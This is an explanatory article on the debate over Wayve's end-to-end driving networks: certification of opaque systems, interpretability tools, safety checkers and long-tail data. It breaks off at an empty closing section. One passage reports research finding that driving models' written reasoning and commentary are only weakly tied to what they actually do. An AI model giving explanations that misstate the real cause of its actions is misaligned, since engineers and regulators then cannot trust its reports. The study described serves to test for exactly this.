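# Criticisms of Alex Kendall's end-to-end approach to self-driving, and his replies

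## What Kendall proposed and what his critics defended

Alex Kendall is a New Zealand engineer who co-founded the self-driving company Wayve in 2017, while finishing a doctorate on deep learning at the University of Cambridge. Wayve is based in London and develops driving software for other companies' cars. Kendall founded it on the claim that one neural network, trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a driving decision, would beat the systems that other companies were assembling from separately built parts. This single-network design is called end-to-end driving. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large number of internal settings against examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer.

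Rivals and safety researchers object that such a system is a black box, hard to certify because people can observe its outputs but cannot readily trace the reasons for them. They also doubt that it can handle rare situations and point to its slow progress towards driving without a human. Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that drivers remained on board when Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers there in September 2026.

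"Self-driving" can refer to several levels of automation, which the industry classifies on a scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 2, or driver assistance, the car steers and brakes but a human must supervise at all times. At Level 3, or "eyes-off" driving, the human may look away but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, no human is responsible for the driving, but the car operates only within set limits, such as one city. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere. "Driverless" means Levels 4 and 5. Companies testing a driverless system usually keep a safety driver in the seat to supervise and take over when needed, so a person behind the wheel does not necessarily mean the car is Level 2 or 3.

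### A double-parked van in two systems

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a narrow two-way street with its hazard lights on, and a car is coming the other way.

A modular system handles this scene in separately built stages. *Autonomy 2.0* (2021), by Jain, Del Pero and colleagues at the self-driving unit of the ride-hailing company Lyft, describes the usual arrangement. In the first stage, perception, neural networks process data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and output a list of objects, each with a position, size and orientation. Here the list contains a stationary van and an approaching car. An HD map, a detailed pre-built map of lanes, signs and signals, supplies the position of the centre line. Prediction then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, planning picks a path, and a controller converts the path into steering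 and speed.

The planner ranks the possible paths with a cost function, a formula that human experts write. In its simplest form it is a weighted sum:

cost of a path = w₁ × lost progress + w₂ × closeness to other vehicles + w₃ × rule-breaking + …

The car takes the path with the lowest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting behind the van scores 10, all of it for lost progress, and going round it scores 12, with 4 for closeness and 8 for crossing the centre line. The car therefore waits. An engineer who replays the recording can check each stage in turn, including whether perception found the van and whether prediction expected it to pull away. On finding that the centre-line term held the car back, the engineer can halve its weight. Going round then scores 8, so the car will go round next time.

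This is the main attraction of the modular design, but it also causes problems. The new weight applies on every street, including one where the stationary van is the last vehicle in a queue at a red light. So the engineer writes another term to separate parked vans from queuing ones, and then perhaps another for blind bends. Jain and colleagues, whose paper argues against this approach, say that new scenarios continually require new terms and weights, and that moving to a new location can take person-years of re-tuning.

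An end-to-end system takes in the same sensor data, together with the route, and outputs a path. Engineers do not write a category for vans or a weight for centre lines. Instead, training adjusts the network on recordings of human drivers, some of whom met blocked lanes, until its paths resemble theirs. If the trained car stays stuck behind the van, engineers have no single weight to halve. They can examine the inputs and outputs, and they can try to decode the network's internal state into a readable picture of the scene, which Jain and colleagues expected to remain possible. To change the behaviour, they must change the training, for instance by adding examples of drivers passing parked vans, and then check that the retrained network has not become worse at something else.

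However, Wayve's early written statement of the idea, *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), keeps conventional control software between the network and the steering. The network produces a path, and the control software follows it. Kendall is the last of the paper's four authors, all at Wayve.

### The case for one network

The 2021 paper labels the older design AV1.0 and Wayve's own AV2.0. Kendall explained the labels in a November 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. AV1.0 breaks driving into components such as perception, mapping, planning and control, which engineers largely build by hand, while AV2.0 replaces them with one network. Kendall added that the contrast is now a little unfair, since every serious company uses deep learning somewhere. He said the incumbents still differ in that they rely on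 HD maps and hand-written interfaces between components.

The complaint about interfaces is the most carefully argued part of the paper. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A good driving decision can depend on details that no engineer can list in advance.
2. In a modular system, the planner receives only the details that an engineer chose to pass on.
3. So the planner will sometimes lack what it needs, however good perception becomes.
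4. A network trained as a whole can learn which details to keep, given enough data.

Hawke and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, who doesn't fit well into a fixed list of road users. In the street with the van, an interface that records only each vehicle's type, speed and turn signal leaves out the open rear doors that would show a delivery in progress. Their second point is about the order of the stages. A prediction module that works in isolation has to forecast the oncoming car's movement before the planner has chosen ours, but whether the oncoming driver slows down depends partly on whether our car edges out.

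Hawke and colleagues considered perception and control mature enough already, and attributed the failure of AV1.0 to prediction and planning. As evidence they cited the many datasets and papers on motion prediction that the industry had published since 2018. These show that the industry found prediction hard, but not that the difficulty came from where engineers had drawn the boundaries. They acknowledged that solving prediction and planning within the old boundaries might be enough, but simply judged this unlikely.

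The argument depends most on its fourth step, which includes the condition "given enough data". In *Machine Learning to Drive*, a set of slides for a talk, Kendall (2019) says that in a constrained setting human design offers analytical safety guarantees, while machine learning gives a quick demonstration but a brittle representation and no guarantee of performance. In Kendall's view, machine learning becomes the better choice only with large amounts of data, when designers can no longer identify every unusual case.

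In the same slides, Kendall made the bolder claim that the performance of existing systems was levelling off, however many engineers worked on them. He based this on California's records of how often safety drivers had taken over. The claim has not held up well. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, by its own count in its August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. But Waymo also rebuilt its software around larger learned models during that time, so the mileage does not show that the design Kendall was criticising was right.

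Kendall's second complaint concerns HD maps, which the 2019 slides describe as brittle, slow to build and expensive to maintain. *The big new idea for making self-driving cars that can go anywhere*, a 2022 magazine article by Heaven, explains why. Before driving in a new city, the robotaxi company Cruise mapped the city's streets to the centimetre, including lane boundaries, traffic lights and kerbs. The mapping never ends because road layouts change every day. Wayve's cars did not use such maps. Kendall expected Wayve to take longer to enter its first city, but said that "once we get to one city, we can just scale everywhere." The company uses the standard navigation maps that human drivers use, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Wayve Wants to Take On Waymo*, a university's summary of a *TIME* article.

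Wayve has some evidence for this. In 2021 it took a car trained on London streets to five other English cities without further training, and Kendall said in the Sequoia interview that Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities during 2025. In Tokyo, it gave journalists a demonstration four months after its first drive there. But these drives were supervised, and a car needs much less from a map when a human can take over. Kendall also said that smoothness and safety carried over well between countries, while navigation caused more difficulty, as did road signs, which HD maps record.

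The third strand is an analogy with the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing programs MuZero and AlphaStar. Hawke and colleagues argued that driving is similarly complex and so needs a similar solution, and Kendall still makes this argument. It is the weakest strand. A game-playing program can practise inside the game itself, where losing does no harm and the simulation is perfect. Driving has nothing comparable, and Kendall told Sequoia that anyone with a perfect simulator would already have solved self-driving. He also granted that a carmaker cannot "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". The analogy makes it plausible that hand-written features perform worse than learned ones once data is plentiful, but it gives no reason to think that a car can do without separate checks.

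### Laughter, a lecture and a change of mind

Wayve's first road demonstration, described in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), used reinforcement learning, in which a network improves by trial and error. A small electric car drove along a country lane, and the safety driver corrected it whenever it drifted. According to Kendall, the car could stay on the road within 20 minutes.

"We were laughed at," Kendall told Heaven. SoftBank Vision Fund's *Reimagining the road to self-driving cars* gives a fuller version, in which Kendall recalls being "laughed out the room" at a meeting of self-driving companies. He also recalls a chance encounter in 2018 at which Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, lectured him for an hour on why Tesla's approach was right and Wayve's was wrong. The profile gives only Kendall's side, and SoftBank, which led Wayve's $1.05 billion funding round in 2024, has an interest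 in presenting him as vindicated. The date is not certain, since Mollman (2025), in *Telling Elon Musk ‘I told you so’ over Tesla’s autonomous-driving pivot*, quotes an October 2023 podcast in which Kendall placed the encounter with Musk only "a couple of years ago". In both versions, Musk did not believe in end-to-end learning. Tesla announced a switch to a similar approach in 2023, which Kendall called "vindicating for me".

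Kendall's approach always had some supporters, and he disagreed with the self-driving industry much more than with his own field. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, invested in Wayve's first round, and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun joined the next. The Lyft team published its own case for a fully trainable system in July 2021, shortly before Wayve's paper appeared.

Kendall told Sequoia that the usual objections to an end-to-end system were that it was unsafe and that nobody could understand what it was doing. Companies with modular systems also defended their own approach. Mo ElShenawy, then Cruise's head of engineering, told Heaven that separate modules let the company swap in new technology as it arrived, and that starting in San Francisco, with its cyclists and crowded streets, forced it to build something that would scale. Cruise was already running cars with nobody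 inside, while Wayve had not yet tested without a safety driver.

### What remains in dispute

Waymo has since given up much of what Kendall criticised. Its August 2026 post calls the old patchwork of specialised modules "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale, and recommends fewer, larger models. Waymo's earlier post, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, describes the resulting compound system, which joins large learned models to separate components and checks.

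One network fuses the camera, lidar and radar data and locates the van and the oncoming car. A second, slower network, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets the scene as a whole and might register that a delivery is under way. A third combines their outputs and generates a path, which a separate validation layer checks and can reject. During training, error signals flow back through all three networks. The data passed between them consists of a readable list of objects and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that get their meaning from training. An engineer can still check whether the system found the van, but can't halve the weight on the centre line, because the network that generates the path has no such hand-set weight.

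Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told the same newsletter that nobody can "just enumerate a set of variables" sufficient for good driving, so a direct competitor now accepts the first step of Wayve's argument. Yet Dolgov also calls a single undivided network "wildly inadequate to go to full autonomy safely and at scale". His two positions are consistent, because the argument about lost information applies when a hand-written interface is the only channel between perception and planning, but not when a readable list of objects travels alongside a learned channel.

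Kendall makes a different argument against designs of that kind. In the Sequoia interview, he says that combining a rules-based system with a learned one often gets "the worst of both worlds", or just adds cost and complexity. Mobileye's system for Volkswagen's robotaxi vans, however, runs AI-led and rules-based parts together, according to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*.

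Wayve's own position is also less absolute than the slogan. The 2021 paper accepted interpretable backup methods to guard against specific failures, and simpler systems to stop the car when the network was uncertain. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in one of Wayve's diagrams, and suspects that both companies exaggerate their differences, in Wayve's case partly because investors like the story. Kendall rejects a second, rule-based driver alongside the learned one, but his position still allows many safeguards.

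Waymo and Wayve disagree more about maps. Waymo now treats its HD maps as a "prior", an input used alongside the sensors, which helps in poor visibility and lets it offer a driverless service from the first passenger trip. It also says that AI keeps the maps up to date, which would weaken the complaint about maintenance. The post includes no measurement of how much safer the maps make the car, though that figure would be useful. Each company's view also suits its business, since Waymo has already built its maps and Wayve hopes to supply carmakers who sell everywhere.

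Waymo told Reuters that "End-to-end models aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale" (Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans*, 2026). Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy than traditional ones, but he would not rank either above the other on safety.

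## Whether an opaque system can be certified as safe

The black-box objection is about proof. A network might drive very well and still be unfit for release, on this view, because nobody could establish that it drives well enough. The argument has three premises:

1. A company must show that a driving system is safe before releasing it.
2. To show this, the company must either trace the system's decisions to their reasons or bound them with explicit rules.
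3. A pure end-to-end network allows neither.

If all three claims are true, no company should release a pure end-to-end network. Kendall accepts the first, and told Sequoia Capital that the system has to be "safe by design", but he disputes the other two. He does not appear to have replied publicly to Waymo's post of August 2026, so his answers come mostly from the Sequoia interview, which took place nine months earlier.

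### What the critics want to see

Waymo warns that a system which turns raw pixels directly into steering commands risks "black box failures". Its safeguard is its validation layer, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. If the network proposes passing the double-parked van when the oncoming car is too close, the layer can reject that path without any information about why the network proposed it. The layer therefore limits the network's decisions but doesn't explain them. It is also "AI-based", so Waymo has to show that the layer works too. That should be easier, since checking one path is a narrower job than choosing among all of them.

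Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's "safety bar" at its scale. He gave no figures. Axios pointed out that the standards Waymo recommends favor the company because of its head start.

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has a similar commercial interest, but its co-founder Drew Bagnell gives a fuller argument for being able to trace errors to their cause. In *AI Transparency*, Bagnell (2024) imagines a vehicle that fails to move off at a green light. Aurora's engineers would check whether it missed the signal, misread the colour or wrongly predicted that another driver would run a red light. Bagnell argues that with an undivided network, engineers can only find more data, retrain and hope the problem goes away.

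Bagnell also argues that checking components separately takes far less data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a traffic light can appear in 1,000 ways and the surrounding traffic can take 1,000 arrangements. Testing the light detector alone takes 1,000 cases, while testing an undivided network on every combination takes a million. The real saving is smaller, because engineers must still test the planner in traffic and check that the parts work together. This is still a good argument that an opaque system takes more testing to verify, though it does not show that verification is impossible.

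Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, argues for explicit rules in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving* (2024). Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so a network that imitates them will learn to do the same. He expects engineers to then patch code onto the network's output to force a full stop, and to add more patches for other bad habits until the code becomes unmaintainable. He therefore predicts that any system claiming to be "end-to-end" either isn't or won't be in practice. Aurora writes the firm rules of the road, such as stopping at red lights, into its system from the start as "invariants", and the system learns the rest from expert drivers.

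The stop-sign example shows that plain imitation is not enough, which is a smaller claim than the prediction. Engineers could remove rolling stops from the training data, or penalise them in simulation, without adding any code to the output. Kendall told Sequoia that Wayve can see in its human driving data where assertive driving becomes aggressive and can "draw a clean line there". He was talking about driving styles, but the same filtering could work for stop signs. It would make a full stop probable but not guaranteed, whereas an explicit rule would make the car stop every time it recognises the sign.

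Some of the doubts come from people who don't compete with Wayve. Eiichi Akashi, Nissan's technology chief, plans to put Wayve's system in the Elgrand van in Japan during the year ending March 2028. In a July 2026 Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, he called the system the "most advanced" but said it was "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". His remark deserves more weight than Waymo's or Aurora's because a customer has little to gain from making its supplier look unsafe. Mauricio Muñoz, a research engineer at AI Sweden, told Yoshida in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?* that finding where an end-to-end system went wrong is "just short of impossible".

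### Kendall on interpretability

In reply to the third premise, Kendall told Sequoia that it was "probably reasonable" five or ten years ago to say that end-to-end deep learning wasn't interpretable. He thinks this is no longer true, because engineers now have "a lot of really great tools" for understanding how such systems reason. He also called it "naive" to expect that an outcome in a complex intelligent machine could be traced to a single line of code.

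The last point is right, but Bagnell does not demand complete traceability. He wants to know whether the truck saw the traffic light, and he accepts that the questions must stop somewhere. A person can say "I thought the light was red" without being able to explain why, and Bagnell expects no more of a learned model. He even allows the internal predictions to be embeddings, provided they capture something meaningful, such as the state of the light. Kendall and Bagnell both reject complete traceability, but they disagree about whether engineers must build readable points into the system or can rely on tools to examine it afterwards.

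### Whether a spoken explanation gives the real cause

The tool Kendall describes in most detail is LINGO, Wayve's family of models that combine driving with language. LINGO-1, launched in September 2023, gave a running commentary on a drive and answered questions about it. Kendall presented it as a way to make a driving AI "safe, understandable, [and] relatable" in an interview for *Microsoft-backed self-driving car startup Wayve might finally have an answer* (Prakash, 2023). He put its accuracy at about 60% of human performance, double the figure a month earlier.

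LINGO-1, which Wayve's Jamie Shotton described to Autonomous Vehicle International as an "open-loop driving commentator", did not control the car, though he said it let people understand the "why" behind an action. LINGO-2, which followed in April 2024, produces both a commentary and a path for the car. Kendall told Sequoia that regulators or engineers could question such a model "to really diagnose why it's doing what it's doing". At the time, Wayve's demonstrations ran LINGO on computers outside the car, because those in cars on the market were too small. Kendall expected Wayve's next development vehicle to be able to run it on board.

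A commentary can describe the scene accurately and still give the wrong cause for the car's behavior. Suppose the car waits behind the van, and LINGO gives a real oncoming car as the reason. A careful human might well have waited for that car too. But the network may have stopped only because cars in its training data usually stop behind stationary vehicles, in which case it would also wait needlessly behind the van on an empty street. Kendall's 60% figure doesn't show which explanation is true, because it measures the quality of LINGO's answers and not their connection to the driving.

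Wayve's researchers have recognised this problem. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), who all had posts at Wayve, trained a model to align its language with its actions. Without such alignment, they wrote, a model's answers "could be inconsistent with its behavior".

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the connection directly. They took four driving models that write out their reasoning before producing a path, and edited the reasoning while leaving the camera images alone. Where a model had written that it would stop for a pedestrian, for example, the edited text might state that the way was clear. Any change of wording can disturb a model a little, so the researchers also reworded the text without changing its meaning and subtracted the result:

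effect of meaning = change in path after a changed meaning − change in path after a paraphrase

Making the text false changed the car's path much less than blanking out the cameras did. That is a severe comparison, because a model without cameras loses nearly everything it needs. It is reassuring, in one way, that a car still stops for a visible pedestrian when its text is false. But if the text can be false without changing the path much, the text did not mainly determine the path.

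In a second test, the researchers erased the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped vehicle, from the images and ran the model again. They prepared 425 such cases across three of the models. They concluded from both tests that the stated reasoning was only weakly coupled to the driving. They did not test LINGO, so the result is not evidence against it, but it is a reason to test LINGO in the same way.

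*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) asked models which things in a scene mattered. At a junction, for example, a green light may be why a car proceeds, while a pedestrian on the pavement would matter only after stepping out and a parked car doesn't matter. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of such questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not produce better paths when the researchers changed the scene. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the result gives a regulator little reason to treat good answers as evidence of good driving.

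CW-Net, a method from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, is more likely to report the real causes of a decision. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a module into the middle of a learned planner. The module converts the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist", and the final stage has to use those concepts to choose a path, so the explanation is part of the decision.

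The researchers tried CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. Tomov (2026), a Motional engineer and one of CW-Net's inventors, recounts in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no such vehicle was there.

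In another test, the car reliably stopped for a cyclist, but the display gave the cyclist little weight. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive that information. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that a backup braking system was overriding the planner's unsafe paths. Someone judging the planner only by the car's behaviour would therefore have passed it as safe.

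The researchers also ran an online study in which 99 participants watched recordings of real driving in Las Vegas. Those who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better than those who saw its speed and steering, including during surprising events. Humans were driving in these recordings. The Rundown notes that nobody has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes, that it sometimes misidentifies concepts, and that drivers needed time to interpret the display.

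CW-Net supports Kendall's claim that interpretability tools have improved. But it puts a readable layer inside the planner, which is close to what his critics recommend. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Yoshida that an end-to-end system needs something in the middle that lets people "wiretap" the process.

### Hard constraints and the map of safe paths

Kendall is more dismissive of constraining a network than of interpreting it. He aimed his remark about "the worst of both worlds" at people who want "end-to-end AI with hard constraints or with safety guarantees". He gave no example, but suppose a network proposes ten paths a second and a checker wrongly rejects one safe path in 100,000. The car will brake unnecessarily about once every three hours. Engineers can loosen the checker to prevent this, but it will then miss more dangerous paths.

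So hard constraints have a drawback, but it can't be prohibitive, because Waymo runs its validation layer in a commercial driverless service. The Motional test also shows why a separate safeguard is useful, since the backup stopped the car when the learned planner would have driven into the cyclist.

Wayve has its own safeguard. The Reuters reporter, not Kendall, describes Wayve's driving engine as producing a "safety map" of the unfolding traffic and identifying safe paths. A May 2025 talk, *Developing safe and scalable automated driving systems with end-to-end AI*, was to explain how Wayve addresses safety "without relying on traditional rules-based methods", according to the programme of the ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Technology Conference.

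If the car may take only paths that the map marks as safe, Wayve has accepted part of Urmson's point, that a network's first choice of path needs a limit. But Urmson predicted a growing number of hand-written patches, whereas the network learns to draw the map. Wayve's engineers avoid written rules because they expect such rules to fail in unusual situations.

Safety depends more on whether the map is independent of the network that picks the path. If the same network produces both, a cyclist it fails to detect will also be missing from the map, and the map will mark the dangerous path as safe. Waymo describes its validation layer as separate and independent. Reuters attributes Wayve's map to the driving engine itself, which suggests a closer connection but does not establish how the two parts are built.

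### Proof from behaviour

Kendall proposes an architecture that is "functionally safe" and supports a "robust behavioral safety case". Functional safety is a car-industry term for protection against faults. If a camera fails or a computer crashes, the car must still be able to stop safely. Functional safety does not cover a network that is working as designed and makes a bad choice. The behavioural safety case has to cover that, using the car's performance in simulation, on test tracks and on the road to argue that it is safe enough for a stated use.

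If this works, the company can show that the car is safe without tracing or bounding its decisions, so the second premise is false. Examiners already pass human drivers by watching them drive. Showing that a network is safe takes much more evidence, because nobody can assume it has the ordinary common sense that examiners can assume in a person who drives well for 40 minutes.

Deaths show how much larger. If a fleet's true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of it driving n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the company needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

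n = 3 / r

American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A company would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, from that record alone, that its cars have a lower rate. Waymo's 200 million miles would not be enough even if they included no deaths, although a company could show a lower rate of more common crashes with far fewer miles.

Retraining makes certification harder. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo car rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who claimed its old safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim". The same reasoning applies to Wayve, which Kendall says iterates its models "month on month". No company can drive 300 million miles between monthly updates, so most of the evidence for each version must come from simulation and from earlier results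 that Wayve can show still apply. Kendall himself listed measurement as an area that needs progress, including finding regressions and building a simulator that closes the gap with the real world. The critics' best remaining argument is that a retrained network may have changed anywhere, whereas engineers who replace a separate light detector can keep much of the evidence about the other parts.

Wayve has worked on methods for this with Siddartha Khastgir's group at the University of Warwick. The university's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes their joint framework, OASISS, which sets out a standard way to test the datasets behind self-driving cars, starting from the conditions in which a car is meant to operate. Connected Automated Driving's *Building confidence in AI-based AV ecosystem* describes a related project, DriveSafeAI, which also covers simulation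 and model evaluation. Innovate UK Business Connect says the methods apply whether a company uses AI in separate components or fully end to end.

This collaboration means Khastgir is not a neutral outsider to Wayve, which is relevant to his refusal to call either design safer. Still, his view is modest and fits the evidence, since nobody has published a comparison of the two designs under the same conditions. It also implies that a regulator should judge the particular car and the evidence for its safety, not the architecture.

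### What the law asks for

British law takes much the same approach. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a human controlling or monitoring it. Ministers must write the detailed safety principles with the aim of making such cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act sets a standard of performance and does not require a company to trace each driving decision.

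UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping on motorways, requires more documentation. The manufacturer must explain the system's functions and control strategies to the approval authority and show that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The authority audits this material and tests the car. The car must also record events such as the system switching on or prompting the driver to take over. An investigator can learn from this record whether the system was driving at the time of a crash, but not why it steered in a particular direction. A newer UN text, which a working party drafted for automated driving in general, centres on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring after release.

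Neither the Act nor Regulation No. 157 contains the second premise, so neither rules out an end-to-end network for being opaque. Opacity can still make compliance harder. A company with no separate planning rules has less to show an authority that asks about control strategies. The British Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, and they will want to know what went wrong and whether the retrained network repeats the error.

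## Whether a learned driver can handle rare situations

Critics doubt that an end-to-end system can handle the long tail, the many driving situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. To handle a dangerous situation, a learned system needs examples of it or of something similar, and recordings of human driving contain few. Once engineers have fixed the common failures, the remaining ones are rarer, so each further gain in reliability requires more data than the last.

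Suppose a company has recorded a million hours of driving. A situation that a car meets once in 100,000 hours appears in the recordings about ten times, while one that it meets once in 10 million hours probably doesn't appear. Situations that rare matter mainly when there are many of them. If there are 1,000, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, will meet one a day on average. The recordings would contain only about 95 of the 1,000, mostly once each.

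Recordings also contain common mistakes, such as the rolling stops in Urmson's example. Mobileye, which sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers, warns in its summary of a 2024 talk that a network may learn common mistakes in preference to correct but rare behaviour. Tesla removed rolling stops from its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) object in *Autonomous decisions* that this moves hand-written code and its bugs from the car to data preparation, where the bugs may be harder to find. Such filtering also removes only the mistakes that somebody thought to look for.

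Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, and its chief technology officer, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, have been making a technical case against pure end-to-end driving since 2016. They also have a commercial interest in making that case, because Mobileye and Wayve both want to supply carmakers.

### Why separate parts might need fewer examples

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, asked how many examples a driving system needs before its chance of failing on a random one falls below a small number ε. Engineers who can test the system only as a whole need at least on the order of 1/ε examples, for the same reason that a fleet needs about 3/r miles to show a death rate below r. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expected training to require several orders of magnitude more examples.

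Separate parts offer a way round this when an accident requires several things to go wrong at once. For instance, a car might hit another vehicle only if its camera system and its radar system both miss it. The chance of T things all going wrong together is at most:

cᵀ × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Each p is the chance of one failure, and c measures how strongly the failures are linked, with c = 1 if they are independent. In the paper's example, three failures each have a chance of one in a million and c is 1.1, so the chance of all three is roughly one in 10¹⁸. Engineers can check each one-in-a-million figure with millions of examples, whereas checking the combined figure directly would take about 10¹⁸. An end-to-end system can need "exponentially" more examples in the sense that this gap grows exponentially with the number of failures that must coincide.

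The result depends on c staying small. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua reasonably assume that a detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle directly ahead than one elsewhere, since the nearer vehicle is easier to see. A small c is harder to assume for two sensors, because heavy spray could affect both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each sensor misses one vehicle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vehicle once in 100 million. But if the second sensor also misses half of the vehicles that the first one misses, both miss one vehicle in 20,000. That is 5,000 times as often, so c is 5,000. Measuring c from ordinary driving takes about as much data as testing the whole system, because engineers must wait for both sensors to fail together. They can instead blind a camera on purpose, but this tests only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

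Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also assume that the car almost never fails while all its parts are working properly, and they give a tyre explosion as an example of such a failure. The proof therefore treats as negligible the failures that led Kendall to reject the modular design. In those failures, every part does its job but the interface leaves out something the planner needs.

The 2016 paper also makes a simpler point that these doubts don't affect. Recordings show far more unusual vehicles at the side of the road than directly ahead. A network trained only to copy steering and braking learns little from a tractor on the verge, because the tractor doesn't affect the driving. A separate vehicle detector can learn from every tractor in the recordings. In their 2024 essay, though, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that an end-to-end network can gain the same advantage from a second output that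 lists the objects around the car. The second output reduces the data needed for training, but not the miles needed to test the finished car as a whole.

### Mean time between failures

Mobileye executives Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prefer to measure reliability by mean time between failures, the average number of hours a system drives between serious mistakes. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* (2023), they accepted that an end-to-end system might reach a few hours, but argued that each tenfold improvement after that gets harder. The following year they said Mobileye's target with carmakers for eyes-off driving was 10 million hours. Public data on Tesla's software at the time suggested about 10 hours between critical interventions by the driver.

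They then worked through the last tenfold step, from 1 million hours to 10 million. In their example, the car cannot handle 1,000 situations, each of which arises once in a billion hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driving an hour a day, meets one of them per day. Engineers must fix about 900 to reach the target. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years, even if every fix works and causes no new problems.

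Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz's estimate is too optimistic, because it assumes that the fleet keeps finding a new problem every day, when each fix leaves fewer to find. Finding 900 of the 1,000 situations would take a little over six years. Their example also assumes that fixing one situation never helps with another. If the situations fell into 100 families of ten, and one fix dealt with a whole family, covering 900 of them would take less than eight months. The time needed to deal with the long tail therefore depends heavily on how well a network can generalise, that is, perform well in situations that were not in its training data. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz admit that nobody knows how the tail is structured, and that it could be better or worse than in their example.

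Shortcut learning, which Mobileye lists as a separate problem, would make generalisation worse. A network takes a shortcut when it relies on a clue that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. For example, a driver who brakes hard is often following a car with its brake lights on, so a network could learn to brake for the lights and then fail to brake for a ladder lying in the road. More recordings of ordinary traffic would not correct this, because the shortcut works there.

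### Why learning slows in the tail

*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, May 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect slow progress. Many driving situations have more than one correct response. Behind the double-parked van, one careful driver waits and another goes round, but each recording shows only one choice. During training, the two recordings push the network's settings in opposite directions. These pushes cancel out on average, but they leave random movement in the settings, which can overwhelm the small, consistent push from a rare situation.

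They built an artificial example in which this can be calculated. A small network sees one common type of input 90% of the time, and the correct answer to it is a coin toss. The other 10% consists of many rare inputs, each with one fixed answer. For a rare input that makes up a share p of the data:

signal ÷ noise ≈ p × √(T × d)

If an input is ten times rarer, the network needs a hundred times as many training steps to learn it. The effect on the overall error rate depends on how much of the data lies in the far tail, where the rarest inputs are. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with a moderate tail and about 1,000 times as much with a heavier one.

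This is a good reason to doubt that collecting more of the same data will be enough. It is much weaker evidence about driving in general, because the correct answers to the rare inputs can be completely arbitrary, so learning one doesn't help the network with the next. On a real road, though, a fallen ladder and a fallen mattress call for much the same response.

The network in the example is also trained on each input only as often as it naturally occurs. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve uses automated methods to find unusual recordings and situations its system handles badly, then concentrates training on them. By the formula above, showing a rare input ten times as often cuts the number of steps needed by a factor of 100. But Wayve must have recorded the situation at least once, and training on one recording of a ladder ten times is less useful than training on recordings of ten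 different ladders.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua go too far when they call these limits "information-theoretic". In their own example, seeing a rare input once reveals its correct answer, so the delay comes from the training method, not a lack of information. They conclude more carefully that the analysis "does not mean end-to-end learning can't work" and that companies need smarter approaches to data.

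### Kendall's reply

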